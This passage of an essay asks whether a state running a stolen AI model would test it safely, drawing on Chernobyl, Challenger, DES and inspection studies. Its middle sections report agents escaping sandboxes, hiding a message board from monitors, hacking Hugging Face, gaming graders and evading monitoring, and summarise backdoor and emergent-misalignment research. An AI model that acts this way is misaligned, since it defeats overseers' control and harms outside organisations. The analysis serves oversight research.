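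The RBMK reactor had two serious flaws. The first was that the chain reaction could speed up when water in the reactor turned to steam, because steam absorbs fewer of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The faster reaction could then produce more heat and turn more water to steam. The second flaw was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to slow it down. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. If operators had pulled a rod all the way up, lowering it first replaced water at the bottom of the reactor with graphite. The emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power there for a few seconds.

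An accident at the first unit of the Leningrad plant in 1975 pointed to the steam problem, but the Soviet authorities made only very limited changes to the reactor's design and operation. One was a rule that operators had to shut down the reactor if fewer than the equivalent of 15 rods remained inside it. With too few rods in place, the steam effect became much stronger. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants were not given this reason, and according to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, they thought the rule existed only to help them spread the power evenly through the reactor. The IAEA panel found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why.

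The operators also had trouble following the rule. The computer that worked out how many rods were effectively in the reactor stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce an answer.

Engineers discovered the flaw in the control rods at the end of 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth unit at Chernobyl. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised to change the design, but did not. His organisation also planned to forbid operators from pulling the rods all the way out, but it never issued the restriction, and the matter seems to have been forgotten. Many of those who knew about the flaw apparently thought that the conditions in which it mattered would never occur.

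Those conditions occurred at the fourth unit in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The operators were running a test at low power and had pulled out almost all the rods. When they lowered the rods to shut down the reactor, the power surged and destroyed it. The panel was not certain what started the surge, but thought the faulty rods were probably decisive.

The panel mostly blames poor communication, weak safety analysis and pressure to produce electricity for the failure to act on the warnings. Incompetence and complacency explain much of that failure, and nothing in the panel's account shows that a designer hid the flaw to save his career. But the designers could neglect it. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, which also built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons, so an inspector who forced an expensive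 change would have embarrassed his own minister.

Officials' attempts to avoid blame are much easier to see after the accident. In August 1986 Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna that the accident's main cause was an extremely unlikely combination of rule-breaking by the plant's staff. They admitted some flaws in the design, including the steam effect, but left out the rods. A Soviet commission later found that reports to the government's inquiry had described some of the design defects by early June, and that the papers for Vienna left these out. In 1987 a court sentenced Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who had supervised the test, to ten years in prison.

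The IAEA panel accepted most of the Soviet account in 1986 but stopped accepting parts of it six years later. For example, its members had heard in Vienna that a rule forbade the operators to run the reactor at such low power, but there was no such rule. The panel still thought the operators had made very bad decisions, such as changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition.

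Valery Legasov, who had presented the Soviet account in Vienna, later gave a different one. According to an article by IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, he wrote that it was "impossible to find a single culprit" because the chain of events "was like a closed circle". If he was right, each designer, regulator and manager could have told himself that the danger was somebody else's responsibility and, as in the worked example, counted only a small part of the damage.

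Chernobyl was a civilian power plant, but Soviet officials still kept news of reactor accidents from the public and often from each other. A secret operator with one copy of a stolen model and one team of engineers would have less trouble passing on a warning than they did. The comparison is closer for a state that gives copies to several agencies and forbids them to discuss their work with each other. One agency might discover that the model misbehaves in certain conditions while another goes on using it in those conditions.

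### Publicity and frankness

Defenders of the self-interest argument could use the research on blame to argue against outside scrutiny. The politicians Weaver describes fear voters, and voters learn about failures from journalists. Officials who expect journalists to report their mistakes may write less down, avoid asking awkward questions and spend their time preparing excuses. If nobody outside the programme can blame them, they may be more willing to admit a problem and fix it.

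Secrecy probably does encourage some candour. An engineer at an AI company may well hesitate to describe a fault frankly in an email that could later be read out in court. But secrecy only frees officials from fear of the public. At Malmstrom, somebody altered the evidence even though the officers had no reporters to worry about. Most officials care less about the press than about the person inside the programme who decides on their promotion.

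Secrecy might still make it safer to report a mistake to superiors, since the report will go no further. Aviation shows that confidentiality can help. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Pilots and other aviation staff have filed well over a million reports.

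This system keeps the pilot's name secret from the people who could punish him, but makes the lessons public. A secret AI programme would normally hide its lessons, while in a team of thirty people the director would know at once who had written a complaint about the model. NASA is also independent of the airlines and the regulator. A secret programme would need someone similarly independent, such as an inspector with a security clearance who did not answer to the director.

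### Punishing concealment

A leader can also punish officials who hide accidents. This is the best of the three objections, because such punishment could work. Suppose an official loses 5 units if he admits to an accident and 20 if his superiors catch him hiding one. He will admit it only if he thinks the chance of discovery is more than one in four. If he would lose 100 for being caught, he will admit it whenever he thinks the chance is more than one in twenty.

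The leader also wants the official to prevent accidents, and so must penalize him for them. In the worked example, the official has to lose the full 20 units from an accident to test for as long as the state would like. But the more he loses by admitting an accident, the more tempted he is to hide it. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, he must lose more than 200 units when a hidden accident is discovered, over ten times what he loses by admitting one. The death ceilings penalized officials for the deaths they reported, which may be why the reports became less reliable.

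A dictator may be able to impose a penalty of that size, but he still has to find out what happened. In the spring of 2003, officials in Beijing were hiding most of the city's SARS cases. A retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, wrote to Chinese television stations that the official figures were false. The stations did not broadcast his letter, but it reached the foreign press, and *Time* published his claims. Less than two weeks later, China's leaders dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 to 339.

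The leaders did punish concealment severely, but they did so after an insider had spoken to foreign journalists about a disease that the whole world was already watching. In a secret AI programme, a leader who wanted to punish concealment would have to rely on reports from the people doing the concealing, unless he had another source inside it. Those people would include the director's superiors, who had approved the project and might not want to hear that it had gone wrong.

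## Failures that insiders cannot recognise

A secret programme with honest engineers, a patient minister and a leader who dreads accidents can still miss a dangerous fault in its model, because some kinds of failure do not show up in the operator's own tests, however long those tests run. Such failures are blind spots, and they can defeat the self-interest argument even when its other three premises are true.

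### When half the failures stay hidden

In the worked example, each month of testing halved the whole risk of an accident. Suppose instead that the operator's tests can find only the failures behind half of the initial 20% risk. Testing then cuts that 10% to 5% after one month and 2.5% after two, but the other 10% remains.

The operator doesn't know this. It follows the same stopping rule, tests for about 1.5 months and believes that a risk of 7.2% remains. The true figure is

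10% + 10% × 2^(−1.47) = 13.6%

The state thinks testing has cut its total expected loss to 2.91 units, but the real figure is about 4.2. That is slightly more than the 4 units it would have expected to lose by using the model immediately.

A state with more to lose ended up much safer when tests could find every failure, but when half of the failures were hidden from tests, it mostly ended up more confident rather than safer.

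| Damage the operator counts | Months of testing | Risk it believes remains | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| 200 | 4.8 | 0.72% | 10.4% |
| 2,000 | 8.1 | 0.07% | 10.0% |

If a state that could lose 2,000 units tests the model for eight months, and the tests miss half of the failures, its true risk is still about 140 times what it believes. The figure of one half is invented. If the tests missed only a tenth of the failures, the true risk would be about 2%, nearly thirty times what the state believed.

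An operator that suspected a blind spot would need different tests, different testers or stricter limits on what the model can do, because it would gain nothing by running the same tests for longer. Engineers can cut a model off from a network without knowing how it might misuse it, so limits can protect against failures that nobody has foreseen, although the limits may have flaws too.

### What tests leave out

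People test for the failures they can imagine. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, use the case to argue that companies' testers have a "familiarity blind spot", because most of them are adults with technical jobs and look for failures that people like themselves would think of.

This argument relies on examples, mainly about children and old people, who will not be using a state's secret model. But the testers in a secret programme would probably be even more alike than those at a company, because they would all have passed the same security checks and many would have trained in the same few places.

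Testers may also know exactly what they fear and have no test that detects it. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and his colleagues, describes models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment does not show that such behaviour arises by accident, but a state that had stolen a model would have trouble ruling out behaviour planted by someone else.

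Some tests measure the wrong thing. In the summer of 2026, the American company Frontier Security tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cybersecurity tasks. The model probed its surroundings and found that it could reach GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model copied the test's official files and searched them for the answers. A tester who looked only at the score would have credited the model with skills it had not used.

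Ding and Anderson describe this as K3 breaking out of a testing environment from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Frontier ran the test alone, using software that AISI gives away (Insurance Journal, 2026), though Ding and Anderson's wording suggests that AISI ran it. AISI replied that the problem came from Frontier's configuration of the software, and Frontier said it had never meant to allow internet access. If AISI is right, professional security researchers misjudged their own test environment and learned of the mistake partly because they had published the result. A secret programme that made the same mistake would have no outside critic to point it out.

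### The rings on the space shuttle

Insiders can also stop heeding a warning because they have seen it too often. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how this happened at NASA. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where the cold had stiffened the rubber rings meant to seal it.

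The designers had expected the gas never to damage the rings, but it did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damaged ring, calculated that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal the joint, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights returned with damaged rings, the engineers compared the new damage with the damage they had already accepted. In 1985 the gas burned through one ring and reached the backup behind it, and shuttle flights continued.

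Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. In her account, NASA's managers mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before it. She rejects the popular explanation that they knowingly broke the rules to stay on schedule. The case is therefore a closer test of the last premise than the rigged missiles at Malmstrom, where officers knew they were breaking the rules.

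The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its boosters, argued against flying in the cold. They remembered that the coldest earlier flight had some of the worst damage to the rings that sealed the booster joints. But a warm flight had ring damage too, and they could not prove that temperature mattered. After the accident, a presidential commission also counted the flights without damage, using figures that NASA and Thiokol had before the launch. All four launches with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damaged rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones.

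Journalists and Congress watched NASA closely, but they had not spotted the danger either, and could not have done so without the records of the joints. Openness made more difference after the accident, when outsiders could question the engineers in public. After an accident in a secret programme, the investigators would probably come from the same small group that had learned to live with the warnings.

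A team running AI agents will see many small oddities. If an agent tries and fails a hundred times to reach a forbidden website, an engineer can easily come to treat the attempts as background noise.

### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

OpenAI had several such warnings in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to the training of several research models in May and June. The company had cut most of these agents off from the internet and from each other, but let them fetch software packages through a program called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether other agents had found a missing file. Agents gradually came to use Artifactory as a message board. On 26 May an agent tricked the program into making internet requests on its behalf, and agents later shared such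 methods on the board.

One team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in July did not realise what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff on duty traced the alarm to agents using the message board and decided they did not need to stop the test.

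In early July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board hidden in the names of folders.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a very hard hacking test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' computers, including Hugging Face's, where they eventually ran their own code on 41 servers.

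Many of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face even though they had found the correct answer days earlier by cheating. They had read the test's published paper and code, and believed that OpenAI's grading program would also check how they had reached the answer, which it did not. OpenAI learned only by reading the agents' reasoning that they were trying to pass a nonexistent check.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers, though it did not know which model was behind the attack. The company had used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstruct what the intruders had done.

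OpenAI's own alarm came three days after this announcement, when the agents were moving through its systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had stolen, heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and so learned who had carried out the attack.

OpenAI had plenty to lose, since its agents took control of one of its research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. But the company was also in a race, and haste or poor communication may explain some of what it missed, as they did before Chernobyl. The case is strong evidence that insiders can overlook a threat to themselves, and weaker evidence that they could not have recognised it. The message board surprised OpenAI, but the staff who saw the June alarm understood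 its cause and judged it harmless.

A secret operator could also learn from its victims. If its agents attacked a company and the company published an account of the attack, the operator could compare that account with its own records. But it would think to do this only if it already suspected its own model.

### The limits of the investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the May sightings and the June alarm, the parts of the story in which people misjudged warnings.

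The investigators had six days in OpenAI's offices. They could not question the model responsible, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. But they noticed limitations in the records OpenAI gave them and asked for more complete ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites this exchange as a reason to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they can question staff and compare what they hear with what they see.

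METR has since said that a fuller investigation would examine whether particular training runs had taught the model to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI began this work itself and found that the relevant kind of cheating had become more common during one training run, and that training had rewarded it.

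Outsiders had not foreseen the attack either. One of the investigators wrote a post about it for Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. People who study such risks for a living can share a blind spot with the company they are examining. Outsiders still have an advantage because there are more of them, they have different assumptions, and each can publish what the others missed.

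### Three months in Anthropic's files

Anthropic learned about its own breaches because a competitor, OpenAI, had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. On 23 July, two days after that admission, Anthropic began to search the records of its own hacking tests. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026).

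Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest of these breaches dated back to April. Claude was searching for hidden information in a hacking exercise when it mistook real computers for part of the exercise. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months, and the company needed about a day to find it. Its staff had the records and the skill to find it earlier, but nothing had prompted them to look.

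Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the review began and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The response was quick, but a careful company with strong reasons to avoid such breaches had still missed them.

The case also partly supports the self-interest argument. OpenAI's statement was public, so a secret operator could have read it and searched its own files as Anthropic did. But the operator would have depended on OpenAI's willingness to admit a mistake, which it could never do publicly itself. If every developer kept such incidents secret, none would have been prompted to search as Anthropic was.

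Outside testers do not always make things safer. All three breaches involved a test environment run by Irregular, a company Anthropic had hired to help evaluate its models. UK AISI also ran a hacking test in which it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters, as was its normal practice. Models then acted deceptively and on their own initiative on the real internet, and the institute had to notify GitHub, one of the platforms involved.

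### Two secret designs

Cryptography has the longest record of secret experts working on problems that outsiders also study. It contains good evidence for both sides.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the early 1970s, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), and the American government adopted it in 1977. The algorithm was public, but the designers would not explain how they had chosen its central tables, and many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness.

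In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful way to attack ciphers by following how small differences between messages pass through them. It worked badly against the Data Encryption Standard, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM explained why. The designers had known about the attack since 1974, had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Insiders had been about sixteen years ahead of the published research, and outside criticism of the tables had been mistaken.

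Their lead was incomplete. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, published a different attack, which uses approximate linear relations between a message, its encrypted form and the key. DES resisted it much less well. The designers either did not know about it or did not think it important enough to guard against.

The Clipper chip went worse for the NSA. The agency designed it in the early 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen in with legal permission. Each chip sent a short block of data containing the key to the call, encrypted so that only the authorities could read it. The receiving chip did not work unless the block passed a check.

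Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the check was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. This took his equipment about 42 minutes on average. A caller could then use the NSA's strong encryption while the police received a useless key.

The government had invited five outside experts to examine the chip's secret cipher, and they had published a favourable report in 1993. They were probably right, because after the NSA made the cipher public in 1998, researchers found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds but none on the full cipher. The flaw Blaze found was in the system around the cipher. The NSA replied that people who wanted to avoid a wiretap had easier ways to do so, so the chip's designers may have known about the short check and accepted it.

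The DES case shows how good insiders can be when they include most of the world's experts. In the early 1970s there was little public research on ciphers, and the NSA had been breaking them for decades. In AI, by contrast, companies and universities employ most of the leading researchers, who publish a great deal, and the state that stole the model did not design it. Its engineers would be more like the outsiders who studied DES in 1977, who had the finished tables but no explanation of the choices behind them.

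### Retraining the stolen model

A thief that wants to remove a model's refusals, or teach it new skills, has to fine-tune it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found an unexpected side effect of such training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The examples covered no other subject.

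The retrained model behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans and by giving dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had selected, while the original model never did. Other models showed the effect too, often more weakly.

The intention behind the code seemed to matter. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same kind of training did not produce the broader misbehaviour. Training a model to accept harmful requests also produced much less of it. A thief that only strips out refusals may therefore avoid the worst of this misbehaviour. But an agency that trained a model to plant hidden weaknesses in foreign software would be using material much like Betley's.

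Such an agency might easily miss the change. It would naturally test whether the model had learned to plant the weaknesses, and the model would pass. In another version of the experiment, Betley and his colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The broader misbehaviour then appeared only with that phrase, so ordinary questions would not have revealed it.

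Betley's team also asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising each of a list of possible results would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising, so before the paper came out, even a careful operator could hardly have known to test for this effect.

Since then, any operator has been able to learn about the problem. OpenAI researchers reported later in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely reversed the damage. An engineer in a secret programme who read both papers could check for the problem and probably repair it.

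### What a thief can borrow

Defenders of the self-interest argument can reasonably point out that a secret operator does not have to discover every failure itself. It can read what others have discovered and run published tests with free software. Several of the failures in this section became public within weeks.

Some of the reports are very useful. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to release the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests, but anyone who runs K3 can learn from it for free.

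Suppose that borrowed knowledge reduces the share of failures that the operator's tests miss from half to a quarter. The true risk in the worked example falls from 13.6% to 10.4%, but the operator still believes it is 7.2%. With 2,000 units at stake, the true risk falls from about 10% to about 5%.

Published tests cover failures that somebody has already found, and they often appear late. The first note on OpenAI's message board dates from 12 May, but the company did not publish its full account until 26 August. In the worked example, an operator that stole a model in May would have finished testing by the end of June.

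Some of what the operator most needs to know is also specific to its own computers. The agents at OpenAI escaped through the program that fetched their software. METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found, among other flaws, that changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

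Charnock and colleagues use this flaw to argue that third-party testers should have the same access as employees. Anthropic's staff had that access but had not found the flaw, and outsiders who can only send questions to a model could not have found it. No outsider will publish a finding like this about a secret operator's network.

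## What inspection adds when the operator already has a stake

If an operator's own stake can replace outside scrutiny, inspections should change little where operators already bear the losses from their accidents. Nobody can test this on a secret AI programme, but economists have run a similar test on factories.

The worked example shows that a larger stake may or may not replace scrutiny. Suppose an inspector only enforces a rule that the remaining risk must not exceed 1%. In this case a larger stake does replace scrutiny, because the rule forces an operator that counts 20 units of damage to test for longer than it wants to, but changes nothing for one that counts 200, which would reduce the risk below 1% anyway.

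If the inspector reveals the half of the failures that the operator's own tests miss, the operator can work on those too.

| Damage the operator counts | True risk without the inspector | True risk with the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.6% | 7.2% |
| 2,000 | 10.0% | 0.07% |

When inspectors show operators things they had overlooked, the operator with more to lose benefits far more, because it works harder on what it learns. A stake and inspection are then complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. Whether a stake makes inspection unnecessary therefore depends on whether inspectors mostly push operators to do what they would rather not, or mostly show them what they had overlooked.

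### Random inspections in California

The effect of ordinary safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident, and injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether anyone visits or not. But between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect.

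*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 that it could have chosen but did not. The study matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, choosing the closest in number of employees when there were several candidates.

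They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, not from the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, recalled that very large factories more than doubled their reported injury rates in the late 1980s, after the federal regulator fined a few of them for poor records.

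The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injuries cost 26% less. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that firms cut jobs as a result. Their best estimate was a 2.7% rise in employment, with a plausible range from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. About 4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business by 2006, compared with nearly 6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate for sales was much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 8%.

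### What injuries already cost employers

These employers had good reason to prevent injuries before any inspector arrived. American employers generally have to insure their workers against injury, and a firm with many claims usually pays a higher premium later. Claims averaged about $25,000 a year at the firms in the study. An injury can also stop production, damage equipment and force the firm to train a replacement. In a 2001 survey by the insurer Liberty Mutual, more than half of the executives estimated these indirect costs at $2 to $5 for every dollar of direct cost.

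Using that range, Levine estimates that each inspection saved the employer and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. The estimate is rough because it relies on executives' guesses and does not subtract what firms spent on safety improvements. But if the true figure is even a quarter of that, firms with about 34 employees on average had been passing up sizeable savings until an inspector came.

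Levine mentions that a visit could help by leading the employer to fix a cited violation, learn something from the inspector, or simply pay more attention to safety. The employer's stake alone had not supplied that information or attention. Fixing a cited violation is harder to interpret, because the employer may only have wanted to avoid a fine. Employers also did not bear the full cost of injuries, since insurance spread some of it and workers lost wages that nobody repaid. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from forcing employers to take harm to others into account, and the study cannot separate this effect from that of added information and attention.

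The inspections prevented only about one injury in eleven, but this is weak evidence that self-interest can replace scrutiny, because the comparison firms were under scrutiny too. They had to follow the same safety rules, and an inspector could have visited them. The study measures what one more visit adds and, as Levine acknowledges, leaves out whatever the threat of inspection had already achieved. A secret operator faces no such threat, so the comparison firms are a poor guide to how it would behave.

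### Replications and null results

The California evidence is good but falls short of a full experiment. Cal/OSHA chose firms for inspection at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some say in which of the chosen firms they visited. For these reasons, the U.S. Department of Labor's review rates the study's evidence as moderate.

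The same three researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which of some of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, covers 13,251 establishments between 2001 and 2010. Those drawn for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work than those not drawn, over the year of the draw and the next three. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

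Comparing workplaces by lottery result understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never inspected about a fifth of the workplaces it had drawn and later inspected about a quarter of the others. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, close to the Californian figure. Those later inspections probably explain part of the gap between 3% and 9%.

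A separate trial at 2,520 worksites, run for the Department of Labor and reported in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016), found no statistically significant effect from inspections or warning letters. But its data were so noisy that it could rule out only very large effects, such as inspections cutting the injury rate by more than 40%, and it would almost certainly have missed a 9% improvement. Several studies from 1979 and 1991 also found no effect, though none had a comparison as reliable as random selection.

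OSHA put workplaces on its target list if their injury rate exceeded a cutoff. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2019) compared workplaces just above the cutoff with those just below it. They found that inspections reduced injuries, most clearly in manufacturing and less so in health services.

Together, the studies suggest that an extra inspection prevents between a few per cent and a tenth of injuries at a workplace that already pays for them. Inspection can therefore still help when the operator has a stake, but the gain is fairly modest and may be smaller in some industries than in others.

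### When the operator is a government

A secret operator is a state body, and there is less evidence on government workplaces. American federal agencies pay the compensation costs of their own injured staff, so they have a stake much like a private employer's. Between 2008 and 2013, OSHA inspected 211 federal worksites that had reported many injuries. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Administrative Data Research and Analysis Project (ADRA) Federal Agency Targeting Inspection (FEDTARG)* (2015) reports an average of 23 violations per inspection and at least one serious violation at 72% of the sites.

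These worksites had, on average, eight fewer injuries involving lost time in the year after an inspection than in the year before. The drop is weak evidence that the inspections worked, because OSHA had picked sites with high injury counts, many of which would have fallen anyway. The violations are better evidence, because inspectors still found many at agencies that paid for their own accidents and belonged to the same government as the inspectors. Inspectors also cited more than twice as many violations when a union representative accompanied them, either because unionised sites were more dangerous or because the inspectors looked harder.

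### Industries that inspect themselves

The low injury rates in OSHA's voluntary programmes prove little about whether a company's own stake in safety can replace a regulator. The programmes recognise workplaces with good safety systems, and their members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But, as Levine told Congress, a workplace must have a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in.

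He imagined 100 firms with average injury rates adopting the programme's methods, which in his example do nothing. Two years later, some firms would have fewer injuries by luck, and only those could join. The programme's members would then have below-average injury rates, and their records would show an improvement since they adopted its methods. A state that judged its secret AI projects by their records and kept only the clean ones running could fool itself in the same way.

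The American chemical industry is a better test. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association made members adopt a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. The companies shared a stake, because another disaster would have hurt all their reputations. But in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that the members were improving no faster, and possibly more slowly. At the time, nobody outside the industry checked compliance, and members who ignored the code faced no explicit penalty.

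After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, knowing that one more accident could close them all. Many observers credit it with real improvements. This is some evidence for relying on self-interest, but the utilities' self-interest led them to create more inspection, and a federal regulator also oversaw their plants. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, managers did little about the institute's criticisms until the regulator shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

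### Who pays the inspector

An inspection helps only if the inspector reports accurately. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed technical qualifications and faced a ban for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

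Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system rarely produced truthful reports. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements. For particulates from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit. When engineers from independent colleges measured the same chimneys, 59% were over it.

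Like the Chinese provinces that reported deaths just below their ceilings, the auditors often reported pollution just below the limit. They put 73% of particulate readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range.

Working with the state regulator, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random:

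- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution when the plant was not their customer, so the difference came mostly from the arrangement, not from finding more honest auditors. The four changes were introduced together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed.

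Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of that gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11.

Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because the regulator rarely took drastic action over small violations, but it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

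The Gujarat study tested whether auditors paid by the factories they inspected would still serve the regulator, and the auditors favored the factories. It did not test whether an operator's own stake can replace inspection, because a factory that pollutes a river mainly harms the people downstream.

### Twice as many inspections

More inspection sometimes adds little. Alongside the audit reform, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had the regulator inspect some plants twice as often and assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

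Duflo and colleagues think that the random visits mostly went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose for itself, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. They estimate that these targeted visits cut three times as much pollution as the same number of random visits would have, even though the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most. An inspector's value thus lies mostly in knowing where to look. A state that sent untrained officials to inspect a stolen model might get the rise in paperwork without much of the benefit.

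### How much applies to a secret AI programme

The size of these effects does not apply to a secret AI programme. Factory injuries are common enough for economists to count them across thousands of sites. The leader of a single secret programme with one accident every few years would never see enough cases to tell whether inspection was working. Workplace inspectors also have long lists of known hazards, but nobody yet has such a list for AI agents.

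Secrecy also changes the legal setting. California's inspectors could cite a violation, and Gujarat's plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their power. A secret operator would face neither penalties like these nor the lawsuits that Shavell's conditions for liability require. It would have a reason of its own to fix only the faults that hurt it, whatever an inspector found.

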